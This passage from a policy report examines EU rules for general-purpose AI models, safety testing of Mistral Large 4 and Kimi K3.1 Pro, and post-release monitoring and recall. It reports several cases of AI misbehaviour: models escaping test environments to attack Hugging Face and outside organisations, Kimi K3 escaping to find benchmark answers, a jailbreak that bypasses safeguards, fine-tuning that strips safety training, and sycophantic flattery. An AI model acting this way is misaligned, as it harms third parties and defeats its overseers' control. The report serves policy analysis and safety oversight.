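| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
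| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model against theft and intrusion | No | No | Yes |

A developer can therefore legally offer a model in Europe without testing it for dangerous abilities if the model is below the higher threshold, although the AI Act has separate rules for finished systems with sensitive uses. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later.

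Mistral Large 4 very probably counts as a systemic-risk model. Mistral trained it on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs. If each GPU carried out 10^15 useful operations a second, which is realistic for that chip, the cluster would have reached the threshold of 10^25 operations in about a month. Developers usually train models of this size for longer than that. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly three times as many parameters and probably exceeds the threshold too.

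The open-source exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, so it does not help Mistral or Moonshot if their models are in that category. A smaller model qualifies only if its licence lets anyone use, change and share it and the developer does not charge for it. When Moonshot offers a systemic-risk model in the EU, it has the same duties as Mistral and must also appoint a representative there.

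Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a European host that adapts a model becomes a provider itself if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that would cost several million euros in rented GPU time, so few hosts will reach that threshold. Also under the guidelines, if a developer excludes Europe, as Meta did with some of its Llama models, a company that builds such a model into a product for the EU market anyway takes on the duties of the model's provider.

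The one-third rule has little to do with how dangerous a modification is. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning Large 4 on 25,000 tokens for this purpose would take about 7 × 10^15 operations, at about six operations per token for each of the 49 billion parameters the model uses at a time. The threshold for becoming a provider is some 450 million times higher. A newer model may need more examples than the older models in the experiment, but nowhere near 450 million times more.

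### The Code of Practice

The AI Act does not specify how a developer should evaluate a systemic-risk model. Independent experts worked out the details in a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act, or they can show it in other ways. The Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright and safety, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the safety chapter.

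According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers that sign the safety chapter must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it and assess the model again.

Signatories also write a safety framework, which explains how they decide whether a model is safe enough to release. By the time they release a systemic-risk model, they must send a report on it to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. After an incident, they have between 2 and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm, with the shortest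 deadline for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Moonshot was not on the list. The AI Office's enforcement powers have since taken effect and also cover developers that did not sign.

Some signatories have loosened their own rules. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that a panel of outside reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their systems became too dangerous, which the panel called "moving the goalposts".

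A signature does not guarantee that the public will see any test results. Developers send their full reports to the AI Office but only have to publish summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Mistral could therefore have tested Large 4 for all four risks and reported the results only to the AI Office.

### What the developers have published

The next table compares what outsiders can see. The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI describe how those companies usually handle new frontier models, with recent examples of outside testing. The entries for Amazon cover only company-wide commitments, not its new open-weight model, Ergo.

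| Developer and model | System card | Tests for dangerous abilities | Outside testers | Published safety framework | On the Code's August 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | None known | Hacking | Security companies, other partners and state authorities | None known | Yes |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | None known | Hacking | UK AISI (hacking); independent researchers (safeguards) | None known | No |
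| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos | Usual | Weapons, hacking and autonomy | UK AISI, for Fable 5's safeguards | Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 | Usual | Weapons, hacking and autonomy | CAISI, for GPT-5.6 | Preparedness Framework | Yes |
| Amazon, Ergo | | | | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Yes |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the frameworks of twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon but not Mistral or Moonshot, though this version is no longer recent.

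Mistral also came last of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which a panel of experts graded developers' safety practices in July. It scored 0.33 out of 4.3, while Anthropic came first with 2.66, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The institute gave Mistral an F for its safety framework and a D- for sharing information. The index does not cover Moonshot or Amazon.

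The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but it graded every company harshly, and the highest grade, Anthropic's, was only a C+. A bigger problem for a buyer is that the index grades companies rather than models. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. They also rest on public documents and on what companies told the institute, so a developer that tests thoroughly but publishes little will get a poor grade. The index also came out three months before Large 4.

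### The government assessment of Kimi K3

Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, got more outside scrutiny than most open-weight models. Moonshot released the model through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American government institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which evaluated the model's hacking ability.

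One of the two tests used was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It measures how far a model gets towards exploiting each of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An early milestone is crashing the browser, and the last is "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's computer.

The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

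| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76.2% on average |
| Vulnerabilities exploited to the last milestone | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed the attack | 1 of 10 | | 6 and 7 of 10, for the best two |

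The average for American models on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 was well behind the best American models but could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if directed to and given initial access. Four closed models had already completed The Last Ones.

K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to write exploits or attack the network. The evaluators had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do. Ordinary customers get these models with the safeguards on, so the table compares the models' capabilities rather than how much help a criminal could get from each. A criminal might get further with K3, which attempts the attack, than with a stronger American model that refuses or whose developer closes the account.

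The evaluation has other weaknesses. The institutes call it preliminary, and they could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability uses only ExploitBench, so it is less precise than the estimates for other models. The simulated network has no defenders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a route for the attack. Ten attempts are also too few to measure the success rate precisely. A model that succeeds once in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is better evidence of the gap.

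The assessment also covered only one of the Code's four risks. It did not address whether K3 could help someone make a biological weapon, manipulate people or escape its operator's control. Moonshot went ahead and published the weights with a technical report, according to The Decoder.

### What Moonshot changed in K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro three months later. It tried to limit the model's hacking ability by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training, so that the open release would not extend what freely available models could do (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot then compared several models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

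| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version still solved more than twice as many as K3. Moonshot took more care than before while still publishing a model that is much more capable at hacking. It can fairly argue that attackers gained little from the release, because DeepSeek's model already did better on the same test.

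Removing dangerous material from training data has one advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because someone who downloads the weights can easily undo refusals but needs time and expertise to teach the model a missing skill. The advantage is small if the model still has most of the skill.

Assessments can also become outdated quickly. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training. A buyer relying on the July assessment would have expected a model that got about halfway through a simulated attack, but by autumn the newer version was performing about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks.

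Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praises Moonshot's frank account of the model's hacking ability but notes that the announcement is a launch post, not a technical report. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model gave harmful help with 0.3% of direct requests about chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when they used a simple bypass.

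### Outside tests of Mistral's models

No government institute appears to have published a comparable assessment of a Mistral model. CAISI has tested several Chinese models, including Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking, which it evaluated on hacking, programming, science and mathematics. The US government sees China as its main rival, so it has an obvious reason to study Chinese models first. Mistral's models have also seldom been near the frontier.

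Mistral let security companies, vetted partners and state authorities test Large 4 during a three-week preview before it published the weights. They tried a version with reduced moderation and expanded hacking abilities. Staged release lets testers find problems while the developer can still fix them. But Mistral has not named the authorities or published their findings. The consultancy Booz Allen, which Mistral quotes, tested how well the model found flaws in source code, not how dangerous it could be.

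Mistral published one safety result when it released the weights. Mistral measured how often several open-weight models refused the cyber-related requests in three public collections of harmful prompts.

| Model | Harmful cyber requests refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% |
| Mistral Large 4, preview | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B, from Google | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 51% |

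Kimi K3 refused 94% of these requests, yet its safeguards did not stop it from attacking a simulated network when UK AISI and CAISI told it to. The test is evidently a poor guide to what a model will do as an agent, so Large 4's score, which is three percentage points higher, is not much reassurance. That score also applies to the unmodified model that Mistral published.

Independent tests of older Mistral models gave contradictory results. MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* shows an overall safety rating of "Very Good" on a French-language benchmark. But Newswav's *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* reports that in 2025 the security company Enkrypt AI found two of Mistral's image-reading models 18 to 40 times more likely than competitors to produce dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear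 weapons. MLCommons tested a model whose answers passed through a filter, while Enkrypt AI hid instructions in images to get around filters. A ministry that runs Mistral's weights has to supply its own filter, so the better result may not apply to its system.

Two newer projects may improve the evidence. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that measures whether models refuse harmful requests, including under common attacks, and still answer harmless ones. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes another project, which found large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. That is a reason for caution about Large 4, but an average for open-weight models could hide big differences between them.

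### Does "less tested" mean "less safe"?

On the published evidence, K3.1 Pro looks less safe than Large 4, because outsiders attacked K3.1 Pro's safeguards and reported that the safeguards failed. Large 4 might do just as badly under the same attack. When a model has had little testing, a buyer can't be sure whether it will turn out better or worse than expected.

A weaker model may have fewer dangerous abilities. Large 4 scored far below the best models on science tests, so it would probably be less useful to someone developing a biological weapon. But it is one of the stronger models at hacking, so its overall capability score cannot replace separate tests for each danger.

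The harm a new model adds also depends on which other models people can get. Criminals who can download Kimi K3.1 Pro gain little from Large 4 if Kimi is better at hacking. This is a good argument that publishing Large 4 did little extra damage, but it doesn't help a hospital that wants to know whether Large 4 will follow malicious instructions hidden in a patient's email.

Open weights make independent study easier, a benefit that UK AISI recognises alongside the risks. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a tester who sees only a model's answers, and not its weights, cannot rule out a hidden aim, because a model that conceals its aim during the test gives the same answers as one that has no such aim.

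Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can search them for signs of deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which this method caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Independent evaluators do not normally have such access to closed models, but anyone with enough GPUs has it for Large 4. The method is still immature, however, and access helps only if somebody uses it. Researchers would often also want the training data, which developers of open-weight models seldom release.

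Heavily tested models caused serious incidents in 2026. In July, several of OpenAI's most capable models broke out of a test environment the company believed was isolated. They obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off the attack, according to The Decoder. UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking evaluations took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations.

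These incidents are a good reason not to equate "tested" with "safe", but poor evidence that testing is useless. Both happened during tests, and OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for them. Woodward and Rogoyski regard the July incident mainly as a failure of containment, because people had removed the safeguards and not isolated the system properly. They conclude that much of the near-term risk depends on how organisations deploy capable models. A public body can practise containment on its own servers without owning a frontier model.

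Developers that test more will find and disclose more incidents. Mistral's lack of a similar scandal could mean that its models behave better, that fewer people give them dangerous tasks, or that nobody has looked for problems. Less-tested models can misbehave too. In August, Kimi K3 escaped a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot had warned in its release notes that the model might make unexpected decisions when its instructions were ambiguous.

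Even with an excellent system card, a hospital would need to do its own testing, because frontier developers mostly test for catastrophic dangers rather than for errors such as wrong doses in discharge letters. The test would have to be large. If the hospital tries 3,000 typical letters and finds no dangerous errors, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 0.1% (3 ÷ 3,000). At 200,000 letters a year, that would still allow up to about 200 dangerous errors. The calculation also assumes that future letters will resemble the test letters, so it does not cover attackers who write unusual ones.

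Public bodies can also change a model's behaviour without meaning to. The study that included the experiment with ten examples also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened safeguards, though less severely. Gomes notes that the study showed the problem in a closed model too, which was possible because the developer let customers fine-tune it. A ministry that trains Large 4 on its own letters to improve the model's official French could therefore end up with a model that refuses fewer harmful requests, and existing tests by Mistral or anyone else would not apply to the new version.

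## Monitoring, recall and enforcement once a model is in use

Even a well-tested model can turn out to have a fault after release, and users may abuse it in ways that nobody tested. Somebody then has to notice the problem and be able to act. When Europeans use an American model on an American cloud, the developer and the cloud company do most of this work. Moving to a European host or to the user's own machines changes who does it, and some of it may stop.

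### What developers log

Developers usually check prompts and answers as they pass through the service with classifiers, smaller models trained to recognise dangerous requests. A classifier can block an answer immediately. Developers also keep logs for a while, because some abuse becomes visible only over many conversations. In the next table, the rows for Anthropic's flagged content and for Microsoft describe 2025 policies.

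| Who keeps the logs | What they contain | How long | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for ordinary API customers | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Authorised employees and contractors who investigate abuse |
| OpenAI, for API customers with European residency | Usage data, but almost no content | Varies | OpenAI has little content to read |
| Anthropic, for Fable 5 | Prompts and answers | 30 days | Anthropic's safety staff |
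| Anthropic, for content its classifiers flag | Prompts and answers; classifier scores | Up to two years; up to seven years for scores | Anthropic's safety staff |
| Microsoft, for OpenAI models on Azure in the EEA | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Microsoft employees in the EEA |
| An organisation that uses a "high-risk" AI system | The system's own logs | At least six months | The organisation |

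The last row comes from the AI Act, whose high-risk category includes systems that help decide who gets a public benefit. Wang (2026) points out in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that the Act requires organisations that use AI, not only its developers, to monitor it and keep logs. But amendments adopted in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Until the rules apply, a public body that moves to a local model can legally keep much poorer logs than the developer did.

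Monitoring by providers has caught serious abuse. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It attributed the campaign to the Chinese state, banned the accounts over the next ten days and warned victims. The attackers had split their work into small tasks that looked like ordinary security testing, so any one task seen alone would have raised little suspicion.

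However, few spies would run such a campaign from a French ministry's account, so developers would probably miss few deliberate attackers if public bodies' use no longer appeared in their logs at all. A ministry is more likely to face a stolen employee password, or an AI agent that has access to case files and starts doing something nobody asked for. The ministry can watch for both itself, and it knows better than the developer what its staff normally do.

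Wang makes a similar argument about companies. The developer knows most about a model's dangerous abilities, but the organisation using it knows its own contracts, legal duties and approval rules, and bears the consequences of a mistake. Wang would therefore let developers decide whether a model is safe to release, and let the organisation decide whether an agent may, for instance, change a production system. The paper is not a neutral comparison, because Wang also advocates a particular system for recording such decisions, but the division of labour is sensible provided the organisation actually does the checking.

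Ministries can monitor only the tools they know about. Gomes warns that if organisations restrict AI without offering a supervised alternative, their staff will use it where nobody can audit it. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let an employee run a small open-weight model on a laptop, where neither the model's developer nor the employer sees the prompts.

### What CADA would do to these checks

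CADA's two rules on where data may go are hard to reconcile. At levels 1 to 3, customer data, including telemetry (technical data about how the service is running), must stay in the EU unless the public body explicitly asks otherwise. But from level 2, the European Commission also wants to ban transferring data "generated by using the audited service" outside the EU "in any case". Under its list of audit evidence, such data includes logs and telemetry. Read literally, the rules would let a hospital at level 2 choose to send its patients' letters to California, but not the logs. The Commission may not have intended this.

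From level 2, providers also may not let anyone use this data to train an AI system that a foreign company operates, including a misuse classifier. If someone at a hospital found a new way around Claude's safeguards, Anthropic apparently could not train its filters on the hospital's logs, though it might use another customer's. The audit evidence, under which data may be used only to deliver the service, could also prevent a European host from using the data to improve its own filter.

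No source settles how auditors would apply these rules to safety checks. The following table gives an interpretation, based on a fairly literal reading of the rules, of what would happen to an American developer's checks.

| Check | Likely effect from level 2 |
|---|---|
| Refusals the model has learned in training | Continue, because they are part of the weights |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Continue, if the developer lets the host run them in Europe |
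| Reading suspicious conversations | Moves to staff in the EU; at level 3, normally to a company without foreign control |
| Suspending an abusive user | Moves to the host or the public body |
| Comparing these customers' activity with that of customers worldwide | Stops |
| Training the developer's filters on attempted misuse | Stops |
| Reporting serious incidents to the AI Office | Continues only if the host tells the developer about them |

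At level 2, a developer could keep much of its human review by employing reviewers in Dublin. Microsoft's arrangement for Azure suggests that this is practical. The developer would lose more at level 3, though the host could probably still describe a new attack to it, as long as the host sent no logs. The Commission's list of evidence also allows data to go to recipients that the public body has "expressly authorised", so a hospital might be able to share suspicious conversations with a national cybersecurity agency inside the EU.

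The Commission's positions on monitoring conflict. In October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office had asked developers about "monitoring how models are used" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A developer could reasonably reply that a separate Commission proposal would stop it from monitoring many of its public-sector users.

### Who can recall or patch a model

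On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter users excessively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and ChatGPT users got the previous version back without doing anything. An organisation running its own copy would have had to discover the problem and replace the model itself, though it might have avoided the problem by testing the new version before installing it.

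A developer can withdraw a faulty model in this way because it controls the service remotely, and sovereignty policy is meant to remove that control. From level 2, a foreign company must not be able to interrupt the service or degrade its quality. An auditor would probably object if a French host gave Anthropic the right to make the host stop running a model. Even a stricter safety filter could count as degrading the service, because it would block some legitimate requests. The developer could still send a warning, but an urgent recall would then have to wait for the host to decide.

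| Action | Developer's own service | Licensed copy on a European host | Open weights on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or tighten a filter | Developer | Host | User |
| Replace faulty weights | Developer | Host, once the developer supplies new ones | User, if somebody publishes better ones |
| Block an abuser | Developer | Host | User |
| Stop every copy | Developer | Developer and host, if both agree | Nobody |

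A hospital that runs open weights has to take over much of a manufacturer's after-sales work:

1. It has to know where all its copies are, including any that a research group has modified.
2. It has to watch for reports of flaws, because the developer may not know who has downloaded the model and so cannot warn them.
3. It has to test a corrected version on its own letters before using it.
4. It has to install the new version everywhere and be able to go back to the old one.
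5. It has to search its logs for letters that the flaw may have affected, and correct them.

If there is no corrected version, the hospital needs another model or enough staff to work without one. None of this is unusual for a hospital that already maintains medical devices, but an office with two IT employees would struggle.

CADA could help with some of these steps. Providers at level 2 and above would need a plan for replacing software, an up-to-date inventory of it, and a process for noticing when an open-source project has been abandoned. If these rules cover model weights, a host would already know which services used a faulty model.

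One of the rules would require providers to show that they apply open-source updates "without undue delay", which could backfire. The newest version of ordinary software is usually the safest, but an auditor who treated Kimi K3.1 Pro as a routine update to K3 would push hosts to install a model that gives intruders and careless agents much stronger hacking abilities.

### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office could not compel developers to do anything until 2 August 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to act through it against any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever that company is based. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes its powers as steps that become more severe:

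- It can demand documents and information.
- It can evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or the model may pose a systemic risk.
- It can require the developer to reduce a risk and, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be over €9 billion. The €15 million limit applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million, so smaller developers can be fined more than 3% of their turnover.

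The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the machines that host it when evaluating the model. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has made a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law.

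If the US Commerce Department restricted a model as it restricted Fable 5 in June, the developer might need an American licence before it could show European evaluators the weights. The Commission and the US government could then give the company conflicting orders, as they can with data under the CLOUD Act.

The July 2026 amendments did not delay the Office's powers over models. However, developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply, and some public bodies may still be running such models locally by then.

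### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers before the EU authorities. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but Virkkunen did not name the companies.

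On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

The incidents were the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still questioning both companies in late November. The Commission is not known to have fined any developer or restricted any model.

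It is uncertain whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it covers models that escape from a test. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and lawyers argue that this puts the incidents outside the Office's authority. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the companies had not meant their tests to reach the real world. They would also find it hard to rely on the exemption for any model already on sale.

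Members of the European Parliament have criticised the Office as too passive. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Axel Voss, a German member from Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's party, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

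The Office is small for its task. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A team of 36 can read documents and hire outside experts, but it would have trouble evaluating many models thoroughly when developers release new ones every few weeks.

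National authorities supervise most of the finished systems that European organisations build on someone else's model, and these authorities are further behind. By March 2026 only eight member states had given the Commission a contact point for AI supervision, although the deadline was August 2025. The delay matters for locally run models because the Commission can give orders to Mistral or Moonshot, but the national authority would normally be responsible for stopping a city's chatbot that runs on a downloaded copy of either company's weights.

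### An American, a European and a Chinese developer

Italy's data-protection authority has acted against both an American and a Chinese developer. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, gave users more information and control over their data, and restored access about four weeks later. In January 2025 the authority questioned DeepSeek about its chatbot. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but DeepSeek's published weights stayed available to anyone who wanted to run the model.

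These cases involved data protection and a single regulator, so they are only a rough guide to how the AI Act will work. But they suggest that a developer with customers to lose in Europe is much easier to influence than one without. The next table applies this to the AI Office's powers. It is partly inference, since the Office has not yet used most of them.

| What the AI Office wants | American developer of closed models | Mistral | Chinese developer whose weights Europeans have downloaded |
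|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Likely to get them, because the developer has a large European business | Likely to get them | Can ask the developer's EU representative, but would have trouble enforcing the request |
| To test the model | Needs the developer's cooperation, and possibly a US licence | Can download many of the models | Can download the model |
| To collect a fine | Probably can, at a political cost | Probably can | Difficult if the company has little money in Europe |
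| To stop new sales | Can order the developer to block the service | Can order the developer to block the service and official downloads | Can try to block the service and official downloads |
| To stop existing use | Can order the developer to switch the model off | Cannot reach copies of published weights through the developer | Cannot reach the copies through the developer |

Recall depends more on whether a model's weights are public than on whether its developer is French or Chinese. The Commission could order Mistral to withdraw Large 4, and Mistral would probably obey, but this would not disable the copies that hospitals and criminals had already downloaded. Public weights also let the Commission test a model on its own computers without the developer's permission, which it cannot do with a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra.

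The Commission has practical leverage over American developers, but using it can have serious political consequences. It opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. The US government then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country. The Commission has since opened a second DSA case against X, over its Grok chatbot, and designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the same law. DSA fines can reach 6% of turnover, twice the AI Act's maximum for developers of general-purpose models.

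Sovereignty policy could strengthen the Commission's ability to recall a model. If hospitals across Europe depended on a single American model, the Commission could hardly order its withdrawal, even if it proved dangerous. It could threaten a recall more credibly if the hospitals had a tested backup. That backup could come from any country, and the same argument applies to a hospital that depends entirely on the French company Mistral.

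With Chinese models, European authorities may have to focus on the organisations that use them in Europe, such as a host in Frankfurt, because European law applies to those organisations. But *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry that companies may be using Chinese AI without realising it, through open-source software that relies on it. Such a company would not know that a warning about the model applied to it.

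### Are local suppliers easier to supervise?

One argument for local suppliers is that European regulators can more easily inspect them and enforce rules against them. Mistral's managers, servers and assets are in Europe, no American export rule prevents it from showing its weights to European inspectors, and it cannot avoid a dispute by leaving the European market. It also gave unnamed state authorities access to Large 4 before publishing the weights. But American developers have given the British government similar early access, so a developer does not have to be local to be willing to cooperate.

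Sceptics worry that governments will be lenient with a national champion. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for the most general models with self-regulation through codes of conduct. Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was one of its advisers and shareholders. The final Act nevertheless contains binding duties. In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive joined other European business leaders in asking the Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years. These events are good evidence that a government will try to write gentler rules for a local developer, but not that any authority has excused Mistral from an existing rule.

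Evidence of lenient enforcement comes from other fields. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years without German authorities catching it, until American regulators exposed it in 2015. Ireland's data-protection authority was the local supervisor for Meta, an American company with its European headquarters in Dublin. In 2023 the authority wanted to stop Meta's data transfers without fining the company, but other European regulators overruled it, and Meta was fined €1.2 billion.

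The AI Act reduces this danger for models, because the Commission, rather than the French government, directly supervises Mistral. Christoph expects this to avoid the uneven enforcement that has weakened the GDPR. However, the Commission also wants European cloud providers to double their market share and would give bidders credit for European origin under CADA. It would embarrass itself if it withdrew the model that many European public services had come to rely on.

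France has a more direct conflict of interest over its planned national assistant, because French authorities are likely to supervise it and it will probably run on Mistral's models. An official who found a serious fault would have to recommend switching off a tool the prime minister had announced. The state would face much the same embarrassment if the assistant ran on an American model, but it would have less domestic industry to protect.

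Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the AI Office treats European developers more gently. All publicly known investigations concern American companies, but those companies also had the most widely reported incidents. The Commission has not disclosed whether Mistral received one of the August requests or, if it did, whether it had to answer the same questions as OpenAI and Anthropic.

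## Proposals for combining European control with access and testing

A public body that moves to a European host gains protection against foreign orders, but it may lose access to the best models and the developer's monitoring. Officials, researchers and lobbyists have suggested several ways to reduce that loss. Their proposals can be compared by whether they keep foreign states away from the data, keep the service running after a foreign cut-off, give users current models, and ensure that somebody tests and monitors those models.

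### Technical safeguards instead of nationality tests

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research group, wants CADA to replace its ownership and citizenship tests with safeguards that any provider could adopt. ICLE's *Europe's Sovereignty Stack* first proposes encryption keys that only the customer holds, which would make stored files useless to a foreign court. The Commission accepts in its impact assessment that this can work whatever the provider's nationality.

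However, CADA would guarantee such keys only at level 4. ENISA's 2020 draft of EUCS required them without exceptions for a "high" certificate but allowed exceptions for a "substantial" one, and CADA's levels 2 and 3 require only a "substantial" certificate. The strictest key rule would therefore apply only where CADA already bans foreign control.

For prompts, which a model has to read, the main technique is confidential computing. Nvidia has built it into its data-centre GPUs since 2022:

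1. The processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts its memory, so that the machine's operator cannot read it.
2. The processor signs a statement of which software is running there, and the customer's computer checks the signature.
3. If the software is the expected version, the customer's computer sends in the key to the prompt.
4. The model decrypts the prompt inside the protected area, and the answer leaves in encrypted form.

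ICLE points out that neither CADA nor the EUCS draft requires this, and wants both to do so for sensitive AI work.

Confidential computing's weak point is physical access, which may let someone break into the machine. ICLE cites an attack on AMD's version that used equipment costing less than $10. AMD and Intel added checks against it, but a later attack defeated those checks. The host has physical access, and it is the company a foreign government would pressure. The customer must also trust an American chipmaker's signature. Still, tampering with a particular server is much harder than copying a log, so confidential computing would make bulk access far more difficult.

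Encryption would also make misuse harder to notice. ICLE recommends that providers keep no data for confidential work, but Anthropic requires logs to be kept for 30 days for Fable 5. A developer could run its misuse classifier inside the protected area and send out only an alert, but its staff could not read the conversation to check whether the alert was justified. Encryption also would not have helped anyone during the June 2026 cut-off.

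American cloud companies would gain most from ICLE's proposal, since it would open CADA's upper levels to them.

### Sorting suppliers into allies and adversaries

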